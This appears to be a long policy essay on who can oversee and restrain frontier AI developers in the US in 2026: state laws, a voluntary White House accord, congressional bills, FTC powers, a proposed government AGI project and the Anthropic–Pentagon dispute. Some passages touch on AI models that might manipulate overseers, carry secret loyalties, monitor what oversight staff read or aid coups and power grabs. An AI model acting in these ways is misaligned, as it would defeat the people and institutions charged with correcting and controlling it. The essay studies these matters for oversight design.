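Critics conclude that such laws reveal what developers are doing but give nobody the power to stop it. A developer can publish a weak framework, follow it, file its summaries and carry on. The act gives officials no power to intervene, even if the summaries alarm them. Publicity also puts less pressure on a developer as its lead grows, because customers are less likely to leave a company whose product has no equal.

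California's government now seems to accept much of this criticism. In November 2026 a state report recommended that officials set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training as well as before release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also proposed wider incident reporting and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor Newsom had recently signed two laws to set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, but the proposed powers are still only recommendations.

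Supporters can reply that the law was meant to work this way, with a year of evidence leading to stronger rules. The Hugging Face incident probably changed more minds than any framework did, but officials were more ready to respond because they already had a law to amend and an office to receive reports. This process may still be too slow if a leading project can do a lot while the legislature debates. If California does get a shutdown power, the confidential summaries will become much more valuable, because officials will need to know about a model before they can shut it down.

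## Can Congress and federal agencies restrain a leading developer today?

The state laws bind some developers, but the federal government has no comparable statute. At the end of 2026, no federal agency can require a developer to test a model, publish its risks or wait for permission to release it. Agencies do have older powers not designed for AI, including subpoenas and export controls, and in 2026 they used both on leading developers. Otherwise, the government has mostly asked companies to act voluntarily.

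### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Each signatory promised to have:

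- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- internal staff with enough authority to oversee those controls;
- an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- a committee of its board to review what the internal and outside reviewers report.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

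Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. As with the audits in Illinois, a company could pass by following undemanding rules that it wrote itself.

The accord addresses a real failure. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored them. Internal reviewers with real authority might have led the company to consider those concerns, but each company decides how much authority is enough.

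The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. Still, by February outsiders should be able to see which companies have at least appointed anyone.

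### The Super Intelligence Force

A task force that Trump announced on 4 October handles the government's side of the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump had appointed its three vice chairs to other posts in 2025: Emil Michael as the Pentagon's technology chief, Scott Kupor as head of the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

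The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It cannot fine a company or send in inspectors. By mid-October it had a charter and a 120-day timetable that runs into early 2027, and the timetable is its clearest achievement so far. It told companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it has no penalty of its own to back up that warning.

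Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The obvious model is FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines firms and can expel them. Clayton knows it well, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. FINRA works because the law obliges most brokers to join and because the commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions.

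An AI industry body without a statute behind it could not force companies to join or punish those that left. Its members would at least understand one another's work, and rivals have a motive to scrutinize whoever is ahead. Trump made a similar point when he said the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the leading project would have the least to gain from staying.

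### A month's notice

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump directed agencies to ask developers for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order is mainly about cybersecurity.

An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Newsday). The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who had objected to the draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Politico called the shorter period the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

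The victory was smaller than it sounds, because both versions were voluntary. The signed order also states that it creates no mandatory licence, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). But a month is a short time to test a model that took far longer to build, and review before release does not cover models that a company never releases.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the arrangement because the government kept the rules for the reviews confidential. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The rules were still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked officials how far the industry had influenced them (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). There are good reasons to hide the details of a test for cyberweapons, but it is harder to see why the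 public should not know which companies take part or what happens when a model does badly.

Suppose government testers find in the third week that a model can reliably break into power stations. They can tell the company, which may well delay the launch. If it refuses, they can tell the president, but the order gives nobody the power to stop the launch.

The president would then have to look for another law. In June, the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models. These controls restrict what foreigners may receive, which under American rules can include a company's own foreign employees, so they could disrupt a laboratory even if it sold nothing abroad. They are a powerful sanction but poorly suited to this purpose, because they restrict who gets the technology, while the danger may be what the model does for anyone who uses it. In 2023, President Biden issued an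 order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, that made developers report large training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

Complying with a request from a government with such tools is therefore not entirely voluntary. A company that remembers the events of June may hand over a model early even though no law requires it. This pressure helps a cautious administration, but its use depends entirely on what the president at the time thinks is dangerous.

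### The bills in Congress

A few hours before the accord appeared, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made early access mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

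Cruz had substantive reasons for objecting. He thought the bill gave too much authority to one board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, and said Congress should not legislate hastily. Passing the bill by unanimous consent would indeed have skipped the usual votes and amendments. Cruz said he was working on a separate bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. His objection does not show how a recorded vote would have gone.

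By early December, members had put forward three other major proposals: the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and they would leave stronger state laws in force.

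| Proposal | Regulator | Access | Main power over a model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Models at least 45 days before release; incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | Enforceable technical standards and security controls | One senator's objection stopped it on 29 September |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluations | Blocking a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
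| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluations | Approval before an advanced model is released | Depends on the developer wanting to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocking a dangerous model; limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

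The MONITOR Act most closely resembles nuclear reactor licensing because the developer must satisfy the regulator before proceeding. The FRONTIER Act leaves the regulator to find the danger and sets no binding standards, so a developer told to stop could reasonably ask which rule it had broken.

The SAFE AI Act draft is the most relevant to a leading project because its provisions for evaluators inside the company and limits on capability growth could both apply to a model used only for research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. But most of the act would not apply for 18 months. METR estimated that Anthropic improved its models at 1.9 times its earlier rate in the year to October. If that pace continued, Anthropic would make about 34 months' worth of progress at the earlier rate during those 18 months.

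None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and Trump opposes federal legislation to regulate AI. The White House's March 2026 legislative plan would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Each of the three bills would create a new regulator and leave state AI laws in place.

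A compromise has some support. The SAFE AI Act draft has one Republican backer, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley has separately called for compulsory testing before release. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, describe OpenAI as the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Commerce Committee. A likely bargain would give Democrats compulsory testing and Republicans a single national standard. That standard would replace the states' own laws, so the country could end up with less oversight than before if the federal regulator turned out to be weak.

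### How far does consumer law reach?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is already investigating AI developers without a new statute. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

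The FTC's right to information is stronger than anything in the accord. Anthropic could decline to show a British parliamentary committee the evidence it had cut from METR's report, but a company that ignores an FTC demand can be taken to federal court. However, the commission normally has to keep what it collects confidential, so the public may learn little unless the commission brings a case.

What the commission can do with the information depends on the words "unfair" and "deceptive" in its governing statute. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. An AI catastrophe would fit much of this definition, since its victims could hardly avoid it. The "likely" requirement is harder to meet, because METR and Anthropic agreed that the catastrophic risks they assessed were low, and the case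 for oversight rests on how bad a disaster would be even if its probability is small.

In 2016 the commission tried to stretch the word when it ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' files. It held that a practice could be unfair if the possible harm was large, even if its probability was low. An appeals court doubted that reading when it suspended the order a few months later. In 2018 the same court threw out the order, this time because it required LabMD to have reasonable security without specifying what that meant. An order to make a model reasonably safe could easily be thrown out for the same reason, at least until somebody writes technical standards for it to cite.

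Deception is easier to prove. If a company assures customers that its safeguards work while its own tests suggest otherwise, the commission has to show only that the statement was misleading and mattered to customers, not that a disaster is likely. This could give the accord some legal force. The FTC has for years acted against companies that broke their own privacy policies or falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. A signatory that advertised its independent audit and never held one might face a similar case. Unfortunately, this also gives companies an incentive to promise little, since doing so makes them much safer from such cases.

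The penalties are slow because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The settlement also gave the commission power to approve the outside assessor of Facebook's privacy programme, a power nobody has under the accord. In 2021 the commission made a photo app, Everalbum, delete algorithms it had built with users' pictures. The FTC can therefore use consumer law to impose outside inspection or even force a company to delete a model, but only after an investigation that may take years.

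It also needs consumers. The FTC would have little reason to look at a project that sold nothing until something went wrong.

### Who would do the work?

An agency can make little use of new powers if it cannot evaluate a frontier model. The government's main testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models with CAISI's predecessor, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews in May 2026. Congress gave the predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest forty times that amount each year in evaluating a single company's models. These figures cover different years and somewhat different work. Still, a regulator with the duties in the SAFE AI Act draft would need a much larger budget, and salaries high enough to recruit people from the companies.

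Government testers have an advantage over private evaluators, who cannot properly test whether a model gives away nuclear weapons secrets because they do not know them. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, tested an Anthropic model for this in a classified setting. Clayton's position could also help, since he can draw on intelligence about how foreign governments and criminals use AI. But few people see the results of classified tests. Most members of Congress would have to trust the agencies' account of them, as most of their predecessors trusted the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

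The government is also a customer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. A large buyer can insist on safety tests in its contracts, which is useful and needs no new law. But a department that depends on a model will be reluctant to see it withdrawn, and Michael, one of the force's vice chairs, comes from the Pentagon.

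Companies have also put money into politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI a year later, and Kupor, another of the force's vice chairs, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group on the other side, which supports AI safeguards. Legislators who want to regulate can therefore find wealthy backers too, but these backers are companies with their own commercial interests.

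### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Trump cited China as his reason for shelving the May draft, and Cruz used the same argument against Warner's bill. The strength of that argument depends on what a law would slow down.

A 45-day review before each release would hardly make the United States lose the AI race. In early December, the best freely downloadable models, a category in which Chinese developers are strongest, were 93 days behind proprietary ones. If every American release came 45 days later, that public gap would shrink to about 48 days and stay there, because the developer could keep working while officials tested the finished model. Its internal lead would not change. American companies would lose some sales, and defenders would wait longer for better tools.

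The objection has real force, however, against the SAFE AI Act draft's limit on how fast capabilities grow. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, a 93-day lead would disappear in about six months. It might last longer, since followers who learn partly by imitating the leader would have less to imitate. Supporters of a limit still need either a large lead or an agreement with Beijing. Within days of the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

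### Self-policing or a power to block

The administration's case for self-policing begins with the companies' expertise. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, and he is right that the companies' own engineers understand them best. Any rules Congress wrote in 2024 might have suited the models of 2026 badly. Trump also argued that a company risks its own future if something goes wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the accord for Meta, called it "a start", and the Republican senator Thom Tillis suggested first finding out which self-imposed rules companies can work with.

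That last argument holds for some dangers. A developer whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits and bad publicity, so it has good reason to prevent a repeat. The argument is much weaker when the harm falls on other people and could exceed everything the company owns, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

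Some critics go further and say that oversight counts only if it includes the power to block a model. The June shutdown complicates their view, because the White House blocked two models quickly and completely but had no settled procedure for doing so. If a government can block a model but can't show why it is dangerous, it may block the wrong one or use the power to punish a company it dislikes.

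Cruz's wish for independent judges and Warner's wish for early access could be combined. A regulator with compulsory access might be allowed to halt a model for, say, 30 days on its own authority, and then have to persuade a judge to extend the halt, in a closed hearing if necessary. Officials could act before they had proof, and a company would not depend on a president's goodwill to get its model back. The power would have to apply when a model reached a certain level of capability, whether or not the company planned to release it.

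## Who would check a project run by the government?

The federal government holds the strongest legal powers over a private developer, such as subpoenas and export controls. If it ran the leading project, the officials holding those powers would work for the project's owner. A milder version of this conflict already exists, because the Pentagon is a large customer of the companies that federal agencies are supposed to oversee.

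### Why some people want a single project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses how to make such a project safer, without endorsing the idea. The government might not have to buy any companies, because the Defense Production Act lets it make companies accept defence contracts and lets the president control who receives scarce materials. A president could use the act to direct most advanced chips to one project, so that nobody else could train a frontier model, but experts disagree about whether the act allows this without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

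One argument for centralising is security. The research organisation RAND found that companies may need the government's help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models. Another argument is that a single project could set one list of conditions for pausing, with no domestic competitor to take advantage of a pause.

Forethought's 2024 paper finds the arguments for merging Western AI projects weaker than they look. Merging them would end the race among them but could intensify the race with China, whose leaders might see a national project as a bid for dominance and might also try harder to steal from it. The government could help several private companies with security without merging them. The paper's strongest objection is that a single project would concentrate power.

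### Safeguards inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse would give the main decisions to a civilian board of technical experts, created by an act of Congress. Before each new stage of a model's development, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that it is safe to go ahead. The stages include the start of training, the first use of the model inside the project, and any grant of wider access to data or computers. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each stage. These rules would apply even to purely internal use, and the project would bear the burden of proof, as with a reactor licence.

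Any engineer could also stop a training run at once by asking a single duty officer, much as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to halt production. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A saboteur could abuse this, but one false alarm would do little harm.

Two other teams would keep watch from inside:

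- An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. It could be led by a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand an agency's records, issue subpoenas and receive complaints from whistleblowers.
- A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage but have no part in managing the risk. The aim is to keep people who want to proceed from shading the estimate.

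A 1983 National Research Council report on hazards such as toxic chemicals supported a clear distinction between assessing and managing risk, but it did not recommend separate staffs because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separation and suggests weekly joint meetings. A harder problem is that nobody can reliably forecast an AI catastrophe, so a precise figure from the risk team could be largely guesswork.

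Human reviewers might also fall behind. If AI made research 30 times faster, they could need at least 30 times as many hours to check it, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

The plan is least developed on power grabs. Hastings-Woodhouse asks the project to prepare for a group of insiders trying to seize power, and notes that the response may require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Such a response could work against rogue engineers but would be little use against a president, who commands the armed forces. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the wider danger of concentrated power serious but leaves it to separate work.

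Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. It also recommends that independent experts search models for secret loyalties, that several suppliers provide military systems, and that more than one branch of government have access to powerful AI. A president could still order engineers to train the refusals out of a model, but that would take time and involve people who might object.

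The board's right to withhold permission also protects against vacancies. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum, its formal advice stopped but the weapons plants kept operating. If the AI project needed its board's approval to continue, an empty board would force the project to stop. A president who wanted the project to move quickly would then have a strong reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with allies.

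### What the intelligence committees could see

Congress already oversees secret programmes through the House and Senate intelligence committees, which date from the 1970s. From 2002 the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and interrogated them using methods such as waterboarding. For four years it briefed only the committees' leaders on the programme. Most members of the Senate committee heard about it in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it to the public.

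In 2007 a newspaper revealed that CIA officers had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate committee began looking into this and in March 2009 voted for a full inquiry. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its documents in a CIA building, on a computer network the agency had set up. The staff worked through more than six million pages. In 2010 CIA personnel removed about 900 documents that the staff had been able to open.

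In January 2014 the CIA searched the part of the network reserved for the Senate staff, to find out how the staff had obtained an internal review that supported some of their criticisms. A CIA lawyer also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. In July the agency's own inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to the staff's files. The CIA's director apologised to the committee's leaders. Prosecutors charged nobody on either side, and a review board that the director had set up recommended no punishment.

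The committee published a summary in December 2014, after months of argument over redactions. It concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about how brutal the programme was and how much it had achieved. The CIA disputed much of this, and Republicans on the committee objected that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved. The full report, which runs to about 6,700 pages, stayed secret. After Republicans won control of the Senate, the committee's new chairman asked the executive branch to return its copies.

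The inquiry led Congress in 2015 to limit interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual, so that a later president could not revive the programme simply by changing an order. But President Obama had ended the programme in 2009, before the inquiry really began. The inquiry then took almost six years to publish its findings, longer than the period from ChatGPT's release to December 2026.

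Secrecy can keep overseers from speaking out even when they know the facts. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was untrue but could not say so without revealing classified information. The public learned of the collection that June, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it.

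Staff overseeing a secret AI project would probably also have to work on the project's computers. Its AI could then monitor what they read far more thoroughly than five CIA employees could. An independent network, a complete log of removed documents, and permission for the committee to bring in its own AI would help.

### Dismissing the watchdogs

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and Energy departments, either of which might host a national AI project. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to give them their jobs back, because the president could send the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

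A president could therefore fire a special inspector general for AI overnight. The notice rule would have some value if presidents followed it, because 30 days is long enough to hand over files and brief Congress. But presidents face no penalty for ignoring the rule, so compliance is up to them.

The president could once remove members of independent commissions only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. That June he dismissed Christopher Hanson of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without stating a cause, three weeks after ordering the agency to license reactors faster. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Supreme Court repeatedly supported such removals through emergency orders before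 reaching a final decision.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled a precedent from 1935. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters and must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises that power. Three justices dissented. The same day, the Court ruled that the administration had wrongly denied a member of the Federal Reserve's board a chance to argue her case, the National Constitution Center reports.

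The majority's argument has some appeal when applied to AI. A regulator that nobody could dismiss might block useful systems for years, and voters would not know whom to blame. But the argument is not very reassuring when the project that needs restraining is the president's own. A board that could halt the project would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the president could dismiss members until the rest voted his way. The Senate could slow him down by refusing to confirm replacements.

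The ruling left open whether the Federal Reserve is different, but it tied that possibility to the history of the nation's early central banks, which an AI board could hardly share. It also left room to protect bodies that exercise no executive power. Congress's audit office is roughly such a body. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. He can investigate and publish but cannot order an agency to stop. Congress can therefore create a federal overseer that can halt the project or one that the president cannot dismiss, but it would struggle to create one that meets both conditions.

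### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A private supplier can restrain the government by refusing to sell to it for some purposes. Anthropic tried this in 2026, and the Pentagon responded by using a power meant to protect the military from sabotage.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. The bans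 existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that the Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove the products within 180 days.

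The Pentagon holds that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and that basic principle is hard to fault. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over some of those uses. The government also told the courts that Anthropic might alter its models to undermine military systems (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

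On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's four-page written justification came after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to deployed models. Lin pointed out that officials had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before calling it a threat, and had kept negotiating with it afterwards.

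A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In April the same court had declined to suspend that designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

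Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Lin's order blocks the much broader ban, and Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

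Lin's findings show how easily a government can use a safety power as leverage. The supply chain laws are meant to keep hostile suppliers out of military systems, but on her reading officials used one to win a contract dispute and make an example of a critic. Developers who saw this may hesitate to criticise the government or refuse a military request. They may also doubt the motives behind a genuine safety order, such as one to withdraw a dangerous model.

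Anthropic's refusal was still a weak substitute for public oversight. A company answers to its owners, and its limits can disappear when its managers or finances change. The word "lawful" also offers limited protection, because the department's own lawyers usually decide what it covers and the president can dismiss the inspector general who might disagree. Congress could settle the argument by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

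The dispute would probably have gone differently with a leading project. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If only one company could provide the best system, it could bargain harder, but the government would also have more reason to take control of the company.

Centralisation would also remove the company that could bring a lawsuit. Anthropic could afford to sue, had plenty to lose, and won a temporary order in California less than three weeks after filing. Inside a government project, the same objection would come from an official or contractor whom the government could replace, so it would probably never reach the courts.

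### One strong overseer or several?

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose dividing power over AI among several centres, which political scientists call a polycentric arrangement. They say four kinds of actor should check one another: people, the state, companies and the most capable AI systems. They borrow from federalism and the separation of powers, and are writing only about liberal democracies with market economies.

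Whether several overseers do better than one depends largely on who can disable them. Suppose a strong overseer would stop an abuse 80% of the time if left in place, but there is a 50% chance that the president removes it first. It then succeeds 40% of the time. Suppose instead that there are three weaker overseers, each of which would stop the abuse 40% of the time if left in place. If there is a 50% chance that the president removes all three at once, at least one succeeds about 39% of the time. If each answers to a different authority and faces a separate 50% chance of removal, at least one succeeds about 49% of the time. With five such overseers, the figure is 67%.

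In practice, the overseers of a government project are not fully independent of one another. The same party may control the White House and both houses of Congress, and its members may all defer to the president. Judges, state officials and rival companies are harder to remove together, but most of them cannot see inside a secret project. Having more overseers also raises the risk of a leak, and each may assume that another is watching. If three overseers could each halt the project alone, and each independently did so by mistake in 5% of years, there would be a mistaken halt in about 14% of years.

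An AI model that refuses unlawful orders could act as a check on the government, partly replacing the soldier or official who once might have refused. But in the Anthropic case, the appeals court accepted the fear that a model would refuse authorised tasks as a lawful reason to exclude its maker. Developers would face less risk of exclusion if Congress specified what every government model must refuse to do, and let inspectors who report to different authorities test whether it did.

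Congress could also require regular votes to renew the project's funding. If the funding lapsed every six months unless both houses renewed it, a president could not keep the project going simply by dismissing critics. The Constitution already forbids funding the army for more than two years at a time. A budget dispute unrelated to safety might stop the project, and legislators who feared a foreign rival might renew the funding with little scrutiny. But they would still have to vote, and they could refuse until their own staff had inspected the project.
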